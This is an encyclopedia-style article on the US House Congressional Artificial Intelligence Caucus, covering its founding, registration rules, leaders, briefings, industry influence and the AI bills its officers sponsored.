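# The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus in the US House of Representatives

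## How the caucus was founded, who has led it and how it grew

The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus (AI Caucus) is a voluntary group of Democrats and Republicans in the US House of Representatives. Its members invite researchers, officials and people from technology companies to teach lawmakers about artificial intelligence. John Delaney, a Democrat from Maryland, started the caucus in 2015 and relaunched it in May 2017 with Pete Olson, a Republican from Texas. Its four co-chairs in 2026 are the Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Doris Matsui of California and the Republicans Michael McCaul of Texas and Jay Obernolte of California.

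Several other bodies in Congress have similar names. The Senate Artificial Intelligence Caucus is a separate group. The House AI Task Force was a temporary panel that party leaders appointed in 2024. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is a newer House group, formed on 19 November 2026.

### What a House caucus is

A caucus of this kind is like a club for members with a common interest, and the House has hundreds of them, on subjects from bourbon to Parkinson's disease. They are separate from the party caucuses in which House Democrats or Republicans choose their leaders. Eckman (2023) described the rules for these groups in *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, the research office of Congress.

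A group can stay informal or register as a Congressional Member Organization (CMO) with the Committee on House Administration, which looks after the chamber's internal business. To register, the group emails the committee a letter on official letterhead with its name, a statement of purpose, the names of its officers and the contact details of the aides who will work on its issues. At least one officer must be a member of the House, though senators may belong too. If the committee approves, it adds the group to a public list of CMOs for the current Congress.

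That approval lasts for only one Congress. All 435 House seats come up for election every two years, and each new House organizes itself and adopts its own rules, so a caucus that wants to keep its status has to apply again every time. The AI Caucus's records are therefore a series of separate registrations, and a "launch" in a press release may be a renewal.

Registration brings small privileges. A CMO can ask for a postbox, internal House mail and a page on the House intranet. Members may have their own office staff help with its work and may write about it on their official websites. The list of things a CMO may not have is longer, as Eckman explained:

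- It has no legal identity and cannot employ anyone.
- It cannot have office space or run a separate website, and it cannot send mail at public expense.
- Members cannot use their office allowances to fund it directly as an independent body.
- Neither the caucus nor its members may accept money, goods or services from private people or organizations to support it. Members may spend their own money.

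These limits date from January 1995, when the responsible committee revoked the certification of every Legislative Service Organization, an earlier type of caucus that had more access to House resources. The House had certified these organizations since 1979. As the one exception to the limits, since 2015 a CMO can apply to become an "eligible" CMO, whose members may pool part of their allowances to pay shared staff. To qualify, it must have been registered in the previous Congress and have shared employees from at least 30 members' offices, which is hard for a caucus with a few dozen members. Only 11 of the 408 CMOs in the 2021–2022 Congress had this status.

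Under the rules, the AI Caucus's work falls to aides who have other jobs. The Committee on House Administration's *119th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2026) lists one aide for each of the four co-chairs. Obernolte's aide for the AI Caucus is also the contact for the Advanced Air Mobility Caucus. In the Committee on House Administration's *118th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2024), McCaul's contact for the AI Caucus was also the contact for the Ahmadiyya Muslim Caucus. The caucus's web page is on the House's own system, at an address that includes Beyer's name.

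A committee of jurisdiction is a standing House committee with formal authority over a subject. The House refers bills to it, and it can hold hearings on a bill, amend it, send it to the floor or let it die. It can also subpoena witnesses, and it has a budget and a payroll. The AI Caucus has none of these. It can invite experts to speak, but they can decline. When its leaders want a law, they introduce a bill as individual members, and the bill goes to a committee like any other. Delaney and Olson did this with the FUTURE of AI Act of 2017, which the caucus, on its page *Our Mission*, called the first of its kind.

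Eckman gave several reasons why members join caucuses. Members can start one without legislation or a change to House or party rules. They may join as many as they like, so they can specialize in a subject without a seat on the relevant committee. A caucus can also help when committee jurisdiction over a subject is unclear or scattered. AI is a good example because it touches defense, labor, commerce, science and the courts.

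Eckman also recorded critics' complaints that caucuses compete with the committees, can give special interests undeserved attention, and are now so numerous that belonging to one means little. The last complaint has some force, since the House had 105 CMOs in 2001–2002 and 388 ten years later, and the total has since passed 400. With so many caucuses, including ones on candy and rugby, the existence of one on AI is weak evidence of how seriously the House takes the subject.

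### The founding in 2015 and the relaunch in 2017

Sources usually date the caucus's founding to May 2017. The Washington Times (2018) reported that Delaney "co-founded" it with Olson that month, and *AI Caucus Co-Chairs*, from GovernmentCIO Media & Research, also places its formation in the 115th Congress (2017 to 2019).

House records list the caucus almost two years earlier. The Committee on House Administration's *114th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2015), in its version of 30 June 2015, includes a "Congressional Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus" with Delaney as its only officer and one aide from his office. The entry is the same in the committee's lists of 16 July 2015 and 18 July 2016. Registration takes only a letter and an approval, so these entries establish that the caucus existed and that Delaney ran it alone, but they are not evidence that it met or had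 other members. The Caucus on the Internet of Things, a comparable technology group in the 2015 list, already had a co-chair from each party.

The registration ended with the 114th Congress in January 2017. The 3 February version of the Committee on House Administration's *115th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2017) does not include the caucus. On 24 May, the Office of Rep. John Delaney announced in *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress* that the caucus was back, now with Olson as Republican co-chair. Both men appear as co-chairs in the committee's list of 28 September.

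The caucus dates from 2015, according to both the House and its founder, Delaney. His office never claimed that it was new in 2017. Its release says that Delaney "first founded the AI Caucus in 2015", and the headline limits the launch to the 115th Congress. Later accounts seem to have dropped that qualification. The year 2017 could still be treated as the real beginning, because the caucus then gained a second party, other named members and a program of events, starting with a briefing that IBM hosted in June.

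Besides the two co-chairs, the 2017 release listed five members, all Democrats: Jared Polis of Colorado, Derek Kilmer of Washington, Anna Eshoo of California, André Carson of Indiana and Debbie Dingell of Michigan. The caucus was called bipartisan, but it began with six Democrats and one Republican, Olson.

Delaney wanted the caucus to help lawmakers prepare for AI, which he compared to the internal combustion engine and the semiconductor. He said they could either get "caught flat-footed" or work out in advance how things would change. He expected AI to do a great deal of good but acknowledged concern about existing jobs. He said the first step was to hear from the people building the technology and from experts who model its effects. Olson agreed that AI would be a positive force. He noted that it was already in people's social media feeds and the digital assistants on their phones, and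 said policymakers had a duty to think ahead. Job losses were the only danger either man mentioned. Concerns about accidents, misuse and loss of control over AI systems would lead to a separate safety caucus nine years later.

Rep. Pete Olson's office gave the caucus's motto as "Educate then Legislate" in *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership*. The motto puts learning before lawmaking, which suits a body that has no power to legislate. In 2017 the caucus's official purpose was to inform policymakers of the "technological, economic and social impacts" of AI and to ensure that Americans benefit from innovation as fully as possible. Its website still has almost the same statement.

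### The officers, Congress by Congress

| Congress | Co-chairs | Vice chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 114th (2015–2017) | John Delaney (D-Maryland), alone | |
| 115th (2017–2019) | Delaney; Pete Olson (R-Texas) | |
| 116th (2019–2021) | Olson; Jerry McNerney (D-California) | |
| 117th (2021–2023) | McNerney; Anthony Gonzalez (R-Ohio) | Anna Eshoo (D-California); Michael McCaul (R-Texas) |
| 118th (2023–2025) | Eshoo; McCaul | Don Beyer (D-Virginia); Jay Obernolte (R-California) |
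| 119th (2025–2027) | Beyer; McCaul; Doris Matsui (D-California); Obernolte | |

Every co-chair who has given up the post so far did so by leaving the House. Delaney did not run for re-election in 2018, because he was running for president. Olson stayed on, and McNerney became the Democratic co-chair. A copy of the Committee on House Administration's *Congressional Member Organizations* archived in December 2020 lists Olson and McNerney together. At a technology forum they both attended, Olson said that the issue of AI "is not Democrat, Republican, liberal, conservative."

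Olson retired at the end of that term, and Gonzalez succeeded him as Republican co-chair. The caucus does not appear in the Committee on House Administration's August 2021 list, *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)*, or in the committee's directory as archived in September 2022, but it was active in those years. In *Congressional AI Caucus Co-Chairs Announce Vice Chairs and New Core Initiative*, the caucus named McNerney and Gonzalez as co-chairs, added Eshoo and McCaul as vice chairs, and announced a project to spread AI education and research across the country.

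At least three explanations are possible. The caucus may not have been registered for some or all of the 117th Congress, which House rules permit. It would then have been an informal member group without a CMO's minor privileges. It may have registered after August 2021, too late to appear in the 2022 directory, which was badly out of date and still listed Don Young of Alaska, who had died that March. Or the committee may have left it out by mistake. In any case, the caucus's own announcement is the evidence for who its officers were in that Congress.

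McNerney and Gonzalez both left the House in January 2023 without having sought another term. Gonzalez had voted to impeach Donald Trump in 2021 and announced his retirement later that year. The caucus's two vice chairs took over as chairs, and Beyer and Obernolte became vice chairs. The committee's list of 22 October 2024 includes Eshoo and McCaul but no vice chairs. This is weak evidence that the caucus had none, because most entries list only chairs. The committee does sometimes list vice chairs, as it did in 2015 for the caucus on historically Black colleges and universities.

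By then, the caucus's vice chairs served for one Congress and then became co-chairs. Eshoo, one of the five original members in 2017, retired in January 2025, and vice chairs Beyer and Obernolte became co-chairs. McCaul stayed and Matsui joined as a second Democrat, making up the four co-chairs on the committee's list of 2 February 2026. Matsui and McCaul had also co-chaired the High Tech Caucus in 2021. Each party has two co-chairs, so for the first time one departure need not leave a party without one.

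The leadership has also become more technical. Obernolte has a master's degree in AI from the University of California, Los Angeles, as CDO Magazine noted when the Office of Speaker Johnson (2024) announced him as chairman of the House AI Task Force. Beyer enrolled at George Mason University in his seventies to work toward a master's in machine learning. McNerney, an earlier officer, had a doctorate in mathematics. Such training is rare in Congress, and it gives the caucus leaders some ability to judge what visiting experts tell them.

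The registration will lapse again when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027, and whoever leads the caucus next will have to send the committee a new letter. McCaul, one of the two Republican co-chairs, announced in September 2025 that he would not run again. He has been an officer of the caucus since the 117th Congress, longer than any of the other three officers.

### How many members it has

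Membership figures are scarce. The May 2017 release listed seven members, counting the co-chairs. By February 2023 the caucus had 32, or about 7 percent of the House. Membership had more than quadrupled in under six years, most of them before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 made AI a daily subject in Washington.

There is no public count of the caucus's members for 2026. The Committee on House Administration publishes only the officers of each caucus, and each caucus keeps its own membership list. The AI Caucus does not post its list on its home page. Public records therefore don't show whether the caucus has kept growing since 2023 or how its members divide between the parties. A current count would measure interest more than effort, since House members can join any number of caucuses and need not attend their meetings.

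## How its briefings work and who gets to speak

At a caucus briefing, outside experts talk to members of Congress or their aides and take questions. Briefings are less formal than committee hearings and usually have no official transcript. Since the AI Caucus cannot act on bills, briefings and similar events are most of what it does as a group.

The idea for a briefing can come from Congress or from outside. Austin Carson, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia's government affairs office in Washington before founding the nonprofit SeedAI, described both routes in a talk published as Quorum's *Building AI Across America* (2022). While he was at Nvidia, congressional offices sent him many requests for help with AI. He also advised his listeners to put effort into the groups that coordinate teaching on Capitol Hill, including the AI Caucus.

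### The IBM briefing of June 2017

The best-documented briefing took place on 28 June 2017, when the caucus heard from David Kenny, the IBM senior vice president in charge of Watson, the company's AI system. The caucus had recently met with Amazon and Google, according to Gizmodo's *IBM Is Clueless About AI Risks*. Kenny had sent Congress an open letter on 27 June, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM Watson SVP to Congress*.

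Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction* called the event the caucus's inaugural briefing, but a month earlier the Office of Rep. John Delaney had announced it as a briefing "hosted by IBM" in which the caucus would "participate". The difference matters because members of a CMO may not accept an outside organization's resources for the CMO's own activities, a ban the House Ethics Committee applies to events. For example, a private organization may not pay for the food at a briefing that a caucus sponsors (House Ethics Committee, 2001).

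A company can, however, hold its own event and invite members of Congress. Members may not co-sponsor it, but the House Ethics Committee allows them to "participate or cooperate". The law firm Wiley explains in *US House Members May Now Officially Co-Sponsor Certain Events with Private Entities* that a member can speak at an event, or lend their name to the invitations, if a private entity alone funds, organizes and staffs it. The arrangement Delaney's office described fits this rule. Press accounts don't specify who paid, but a host that covers the cost of its own event is not giving anything to the caucus.

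Experts may also speak at events a caucus runs itself. In the ethics manual's example, an academic may address an informal caucus and hand out a report he has already written, but may not become a regular member. The House has since allowed members to co-sponsor some constituent events with charities, but the House Ethics Committee (2024) said this exception does not cover CMOs.

Delaney wanted the briefings to give lawmakers a "balanced perspective", so that they would base policy debates on facts rather than fear of mass unemployment. He told reporters that when his colleagues heard about AI, they thought of the *Terminator* films and the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines become far more capable than people. He expected millions of smaller steps first, and wanted industry and government to discuss jobs and the ethics of algorithmic decisions along the way.

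He compared AI to globalization, which he thought had done more good than harm. But he thought the government had failed people it should have known would lose out, and he did not want to repeat that mistake with AI. He said it was too early to settle on solutions, but that anyone who expected a lot of disruption and wanted the government to manage it would have to find the money, perhaps through a "robot tax" on automation. In the short term, he thought it more realistic to subsidize wages for work that society needs but the market pays poorly.

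Kenny was more dismissive of the danger. In the letter he rejected the "dystopian views" of people who predicted huge job losses or an AI "overlord", and argued from history that AI would not replace human workers. He called both a robot tax and a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, "short term cop-outs". He thought the real problem was a shortage of people with the skills to work alongside AI, so schools should emphasize skills over degrees. Many of these jobs needed technical training but not always a bachelor's degree.

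The Hill's *Lawmakers prepare for forthcoming effects of AI on the economy* reported that Delaney and Kenny both played down the threat to jobs when they spoke to reporters that day, as did Dean Garfield, the head of a trade association that represented Google, Facebook and Apple. Kenny said that people had a right to know how an AI system reached a decision, and that IBM had built Watson to show its reasoning. Delaney said he might consider a law on transparency if the industry did not do enough on its own. He was therefore more open than Kenny to both taxes and regulation, which is some evidence that the host of a briefing does not dictate what the chairman thinks.

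Neither Nextgov nor The Hill mentioned a speaker who disagreed with Kenny about the risks, though such people were easy to find. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Gizmodo that the "fearful prophets" included Nobel laureates in economics and many leading AI researchers. He compared AI to nuclear power, where an engineer who studies meltdowns helps the industry. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, thought the letter read like a corporate press release. Kenny had written that critical decisions would still require human judgment. Tallinn replied that this would be true only if researchers first found a way to make autonomous systems hand back control.

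Delaney and Olson introduced the FUTURE of AI Act that December.

### The record since then

Academics appeared early too. Congressional AI Caucus' *Videos* records that in October 2017 the caucus posted an online discussion with Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and Sebastian Thrun, a former Stanford professor who had founded Google's X laboratory. Other briefings were only for aides. Alliance for Innovative Regulation's *Congressional AI Caucus Briefing* describes an undated virtual session that the caucus arranged to teach congressional staff about the AI market and how Congress could promote safe AI.

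The caucus's most ambitious project was AI Across America, which held forums outside Washington with SeedAI. The caucus's leaders had announced this education project in the 117th Congress. The caucus promised to announce "lines of effort and potential outputs for this Congress" after an exploratory period.

The first forum met in the San Francisco Bay Area on 2 June 2022, with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) as a partner. The invitation, in TheBridge's *Community connecting tech, policy and politics*, named Anna Eshoo, then a vice chair, and 16 organizations. Fourteen were companies, including Google, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir and Scale AI, and the other two were the group Black in AI and the California College of the Arts. The program included off-the-record discussions of how to test AI, how government could use it and what communities needed to build it.

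Carson deliberately held the second forum somewhere very different, on Chicago's South Side, some time before October 2022. A third, in Houston, was meant to start partnerships for AI training, research and jobs. McCaul and Carson promoted it in an InnovationMap column, *Now is the time to plan for the future*. They wrote the column after the CHIPS and Science Act became law in August 2022 and while McCaul was still vice chair, so the Houston forum fell between August 2022 and January 2023. Carson mentioned a fourth forum, in Washington, in his *Written Comments* to a Senate forum on AI.

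SeedAI expanded the forums into Hack the Future, a series of practical events that had reached more than 250 students by September 2024, according to *Testimony of Denzel Wilson* (Wilson, 2024). SeedAI also helped organize a public test of AI models at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, where 2,244 people tried to expose flaws in models from companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Wilson named the AI Caucus as a planning partner but did not say what it contributed. Carson drew policy recommendations from SeedAI's work, such as spending $2.6 billion over six years on a shared national system of computers and data for AI researchers. Neither Carson nor Wilson mentioned a report from the caucus or the "outputs" its leaders had promised.

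After ChatGPT appeared, the guests became better known. Eshoo, by then co-chair, hosted briefings for lawmakers and their staff by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in January 2023 and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman in May. *Time* credited these briefings to Eshoo without naming the caucus, so they may have been her own events, though they served the caucus's purpose. The caucus itself held a panel on uses of AI on 21 September 2023. Akin's *Congressional AI Caucus Convenes Panel on Advancing AI* (2023) reported that Tom Siebel, chief executive of the software company C3 AI, called for "straightforward legislation" to make AI safe.

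There is little public evidence of more recent briefings, and none has been found for 2025 or 2026. The caucus's current home page lists its purpose and its four chairs but no events. The caucus may well have kept meeting, since briefings for aides can easily go without any public record. Lawmakers have also had places outside the caucus to learn about AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* describes a 2026 roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held with AI executives and academics, and Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a three-day course that Stanford scheduled for that August.

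### How many people the briefings reach

While McNerney still led the caucus, he told GovernmentCIO Media & Research that its meetings drew about 15 members of Congress on average. He presented this as a success because caucus meetings usually draw few members, and added that aides packed the room "shoulder to shoulder" even on days when people were leaving town. In 2023 he told Gulf News that a typical session had drawn about 18 or 20, but cited this as a sign of how hard it had been to interest his colleagues.

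The two accounts are compatible, since twenty members would be a good turnout for a caucus but are less than 5 percent of the House. The aides may matter more, because they do much of the work on bills and advise the members who stayed away. Carson warned, though, that even the most enthusiastic aides rarely knew AI in depth. They had usually learned about it from a few meetings and from preparing for hearings, while following a dozen other subjects.

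Congressional interest in AI rose sharply after ChatGPT's release. Gulf News described lawmakers crowding into briefings in 2023, including sessions with Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) professors that party leaders in both chambers had arranged. The article gave no new attendance figure for the AI Caucus, so it is better evidence of interest across Congress than in the caucus itself. Goba (2023), in *The caucus trying to prevent AI-pocalypse*, reported that the caucus wanted to recruit members, get aides who understood AI into their offices and build education programs for the rest of Congress.

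Attendance at a briefing doesn't show how much members learned. Senator Jacky Rosen, a former programmer who left one 2023 Senate briefing early, said some lawmakers there were still asking how AI learns and where it gets its data. A member might also learn a great deal and still vote as before, because party, constituents and donors also influence votes.

Political scientists have studied caucuses in general. Eckman cites a 1998 book by Susan Webb Hammond and a 2003 study of the Diabetes Caucus by Eileen Burgin on inviting outside speakers, and lists exchanging information as one reason caucuses exist. To show that a briefing changed what members knew, or that those who attended passed on what they learned to colleagues, a researcher would need to compare attendees with similar members who did not attend, before and after the event. McNerney's estimates can't be used for this comparison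 because they don't identify who attended.

### Industry's part in the teaching

Companies with a stake in AI rules have done much of the briefing. IBM, Amazon and Google were among the caucus's first guests in 2017, and executives from AI companies were its most prominent speakers in 2023. The risk is that they will mix explanation with advocacy, more than that they will lie. Kenny did this when he described what Watson could do and also argued against taxing automation. Futurism's *IBM is Challenging Congress's Apocalyptic Perceptions of AI* called IBM's visit lobbying.

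Carson's advice to companies helps explain why they make the effort. He told them to be useful to groups like the AI Caucus in ways that also addressed their own concerns, and said that with enough groundwork they could "get ahead of lobbying". He also urged them to be honest and not to try to capture the groups they helped. Carson had worked in Congress himself, as McCaul's legislative director, before Nvidia and SeedAI, according to Stanford HAI's *Austin Carson*. The outside interests also include a foundation, Open Philanthropy, which works on risks from advanced AI. According to its *SeedAI — General Support* (2025), it recommended a $1.6 million grant to SeedAI in March 2025, which was too late to have paid for the forums.

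A second worry is that members may profit from the industry they are learning about. In March 2018 a columnist for The Washington Times suggested that AI was good for lawmakers "looking for the next lucrative investment". The column's evidence, however, was campaign donations, not personal investments. It listed $73,250 from Foundry Group, a venture capital firm that had backed AI companies, to Jared Polis since 2007; $19,200 from Microsoft to Derek Kilmer in 2017 and 2018; and $70,600 from JPMorgan Chase, a bank that used AI, to Delaney. Such donations can buy access or goodwill, but large companies give for many reasons, and Microsoft is a major employer in Kilmer's home state.

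Stock ownership is an issue across Congress. Campaign Legal Center's *Congressional Stock Trading by the Numbers* (2025) found that 48 percent of the 533 members with public filings owned stock, and noted that they may trade it even when it conflicts with their duties. CREW's *Four senators bought AI stock while Senate considered deregulating AI* reported that four senators or their families bought Google stock in a single month. These findings don't show what stock the AI Caucus's members own, but they make it reasonable to ask.

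The main argument for inviting industry speakers is that they know the most about AI. Eshoo told Time that she had not come to Congress from an AI job at Google, and that lawmakers who did not understand AI could not make decisions about it. Congress also has trouble hiring its own experts because it pays far less than Silicon Valley. In the 1990s it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on such subjects. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, went much further in 2023, saying that nobody in government could get the rules right, while industry roughly could.

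Sarah West, the managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called this "a convenient narrative" that shifts accountability from elected officials to the companies that benefit. Anna Lenhart, a former House aide, argued that lawmakers need to understand what a technology does to society, not every detail of how it works. Her argument weakens Schmidt's case considerably, because an OpenAI engineer may be the best person to explain a model but has no special authority on who should bear the cost if it puts people out of work.

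Defenders also point out that Congress hears from academics and critics. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer said his office had met with close to 100 outside experts, including critics. The AI Caucus has heard from academics, but few of the known speakers at its events are prominent critics of the industry. Academics are not always independent of the industry. Thrun had worked for Google, and Aleksander Madry, one of the MIT professors who briefed the House in 2023, went on leave within months to work at OpenAI. Representative Mark Takano wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment so that Congress would have expertise "not tainted or connected to commercial interests".

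## What its leaders have legislated

A caucus cannot introduce bills, so any "AI Caucus bill" is a bill sponsored by individual members. The caucus may have helped, for example by bringing two sponsors together, but a co-chair's name on a bill doesn't prove that it did, because members regularly cosponsor bills with colleagues from their party, state or committee.

The table lists the main AI bills that the caucus's officers have sponsored, along with two from members who held no caucus office at the time.

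| Bill | Lead sponsor and caucus office then | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| FUTURE of AI Act, H.R. 4625 (2017) | Delaney, co-chair | Died in committee |
| AI in Government Act, H.R. 2575 (2019) | McNerney, co-chair | Passed the House; became law inside a spending act |
| National AI Research Resource Task Force Act, H.R. 7096 (2020) | Eshoo, none | Became law inside a defense act |
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, H.R. 2894 (2023) | Ted Lieu (D-California), none | Did not pass |
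| CREATE AI Act, H.R. 5077 (2023) | Eshoo, co-chair | Did not pass |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 6881 (2023) | Beyer, vice chair | Did not pass |
| CREATE AI Act, H.R. 2385 (2025) | Obernolte, co-chair | Not law by June 2026 |
| GUARDRAILS Act, H.R. 8031 (2026) | Beyer, co-chair | In committee in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (2026) | Obernolte, co-chair | Not law by December 2026 |

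### From an advisory committee to rules for agencies

Delaney introduced the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* that December, with Olson as a cosponsor. It would have required the Commerce Department to set up a committee of outside experts on AI. Of its 19 voting members, six would have come from industry, six from civil society, five from research and two from labor groups. The committee would have had 540 days to report on topics including jobs, bias, privacy and whether AI was outpacing consumer protection law. It would also have advised on artificial general intelligence, which the bill defined as a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across many kinds of behavior, but none of the bill's study questions concerned losing control of such a system.

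Delaney's reason for the bill was that Japan, China and Canada had national AI strategies and the United States did not. "Do I think we're a little late? Obviously," he said in Bloomberg Law's *Tech on the Hill with Rep. John Delaney*. Three senators introduced a matching bill the same day, and the Office of Sen. Maria Cantwell's *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill* (2017) quoted Delaney and Olson as co-chairs of the caucus. The House referred the bill to six committees. The last action listed in ProPublica's *H.R.4625* is a referral to a subcommittee in May 2018.

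Delaney's bill did not pass, but Congress later called for a very similar committee. The National AI Initiative Act, which Congress passed as Division E of the defense act for fiscal year 2021, required the Commerce Secretary to create a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee with members from universities, companies and civil society. Delaney had left Congress by then. Eddie Bernice Johnson, who had formal power over the subject as chair of the Science Committee, sponsored the House version. Congress had already put a definition of AI very similar to Delaney's into the defense act for fiscal year 2019.

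McNerney's AI in Government Act dealt with federal agencies' own use of AI. It would create a center of expertise in the General Services Administration, which provides shared services to other agencies. The White House budget office would have to issue guidance on AI, and each agency would then write a plan for following it. The government's personnel office would identify the skills needed for AI jobs and create or revise a job category for that work. McNerney introduced the bill in May 2019 with Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican. The House passed it by voice vote on 14 September 2020, according to LegiScan's *AI in Government Act of 2020*.

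The AI in Government Act is the clearest case of a sitting co-chair's bill becoming law. McNerney and Olson were both co-chairs when they promoted it at a conference that October. Olson warned that China and other countries would overtake the United States unless the federal government moved quickly, Smith reported for MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The Senate never voted on McNerney's bill, but Congress included the act in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, which became law on 27 December 2020, according to AGORA's *AI in Government Act of 2020*.

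After ChatGPT's release, the caucus's officers began proposing rules for the companies that build AI. Beyer's AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which Eshoo cosponsored, would have had the Federal Trade Commission set rules on what developers of large models must disclose about their training data and the models' limits. Eshoo also joined Lieu and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, on a bill for a national commission to recommend AI rules, much as Delaney had proposed six years earlier. Another Eshoo bill would have required a study of how AI could help someone create a dangerous pathogen, Time reported.

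Lieu sponsored the nuclear bill, and Beyer and Buck cosponsored it. It would have barred federal money for any system that let AI launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. It did not pass, but the defense act for fiscal year 2025 included a weaker statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

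### The national research computing resource

The caucus's leaders have worked longest on a shared national system of computers and data for AI research. Training a large model takes more computing power than most universities can afford, so academics struggle to study or compete with what companies build. In June 2020 Eshoo introduced *H.R. 7096* (2020), which directed the National Science Foundation and the White House science office to form a 12-member task force to plan a public alternative. The American Institute of Physics summary *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* describes the proposed resource as computing power housed alongside public datasets, with educational tools and user support.

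Neither Eshoo nor her Republican partner, Gonzalez, held a caucus office then. McNerney did, and LegiScan's *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* lists him as a cosponsor. The sponsors of the Senate version were Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, who had founded the Senate AI Caucus the year before. MeriTalk reported that Portman argued the country needed a "national research cloud" to stay ahead of China, and that a group of leading universities backed the bill.

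H.R. 7096 died in the House Science Committee, but its contents became section 5106 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, Public Law 116-283. Congress passes such an act every year, so it is a good place to attach smaller bills that might never get their own vote. The House approved the final text on 8 December 2020, and *Legislative roundup end of year sprint includes major AI proposals*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, noted its AI provisions at the time. President Trump vetoed the act for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

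Section 5106 paid for a plan but did not fund any computers. In its January 2023 report, the task force recommended the $2.6 billion in spending that Austin Carson of SeedAI later urged the Senate to support. President Biden ordered a pilot in October 2023, and the National Science Foundation launched it in January 2024. The pilot gave researchers access to computing from government agencies and from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft.

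A pilot that depends on an executive order and yearly budgets can end when either changes. The CREATE AI Act would write the resource into law. Eshoo introduced it in July 2023 with McCaul, Beyer and Obernolte, so all four of the caucus's officers backed it. It is the closest the caucus has to a bill of its own. It did not pass, and Obernolte and Beyer introduced a new version in March 2025. Beyer called it "wildly bipartisan" in Nextgov/FCW's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025). He said it would give every American access to the tools for building AI, not just to products like ChatGPT.

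Obernolte was also "really optimistic" about the bill, but at an event that spring Beyer said House committees had not yet taken up any of the reintroduced AI bills, MeriTalk reported. Members were busy keeping the government open and repealing Biden-era regulations. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, included the resource in a much larger draft bill, the Great American AI Act, according to AI Brief (2026). This suggests that Congress had not yet made the resource permanent, and there is no public sign that it did so later in the year.

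Even under a permanent law, Congress would still have to fund the resource each year. That may be why such a popular idea has moved so slowly, since planning the resource was cheap but running it could cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

### How to count a caucus's laws

The Senate AI Caucus does keep a tally. Senate AI Caucus' *Artificial Intelligence Caucus* says that the group "has had 15 bills become law" since 2019, and gives five as examples:

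- the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act
- the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act
- the AI in Government Act
- the Deepfake Report Act
- the AI for the Armed Forces Act

All five became law as parts of two acts, the spending act of 27 December 2020 and the defense act of 1 January 2021.

Two of the five also appear in the table above. By the same method, the House AI Caucus could claim the AI in Government Act through McNerney and, with a looser definition, the task force act through Eshoo, who became an officer later. Adding the two caucuses' totals would therefore count the same laws twice. Portman was also only one of four lead sponsors of the Senate version of the AI in Government Act, all named in the title of Vote Smart's *House Passes Gardner, Schatz, Portman, Harris Bipartisan Legislation*.

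A count also gives every law the same weight. The Deepfake Report Act, which required a yearly assessment from the Department of Homeland Security, counts as much as the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which helped launch a government-wide research program.

The tally still shows that senators in the caucus have repeatedly persuaded negotiators to include their proposals in bills that were going to pass anyway. A caucus could plausibly help with that by giving a sponsor allies in both parties, but the same people might have cooperated without one. Beyer estimated in 2025 that only about 30 House members "dive deep on AI". With so few specialists, a serious AI bill is likely to have a caucus officer's name on it whether or not the caucus played any part.

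### Where the four co-chairs stand on state laws

The co-chairs agree on research but disagree on whether Congress should override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

Obernolte defended the moratorium on state AI regulation, saying it would protect small companies, which find it harder than large ones to follow many sets of rules. He also thought that states with their own laws would fight any federal one. He said in IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* that state legislators "feel a creative ownership over their frameworks", and he blamed them for the failure of a federal privacy law the year before. This is his best argument for moving early, since each new state law will have people who want to defend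 it. By February 2026 he was calling the moratorium "very misunderstood". He said in Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says* (2026) that he had never meant it as a long-term solution, but that the federal government still had to "go first".

Matsui and Beyer oppose removing state protections before federal ones exist. In November 2025, a letter from the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025) objected to a renewed push for a moratorium and to an executive order that Trump was preparing. It cited reports that chatbots had encouraged suicides, including that of 16-year-old Adam Raine, and said it would be "especially irresponsible" to stop states from acting.

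Trump signed the order on 11 December. Beyer called it "a terrible idea" the same day in a statement from his office, *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response To Trump's AI Order* (2025). The headline used his caucus title, but he was not speaking for the caucus, whose other leaders included Obernolte.

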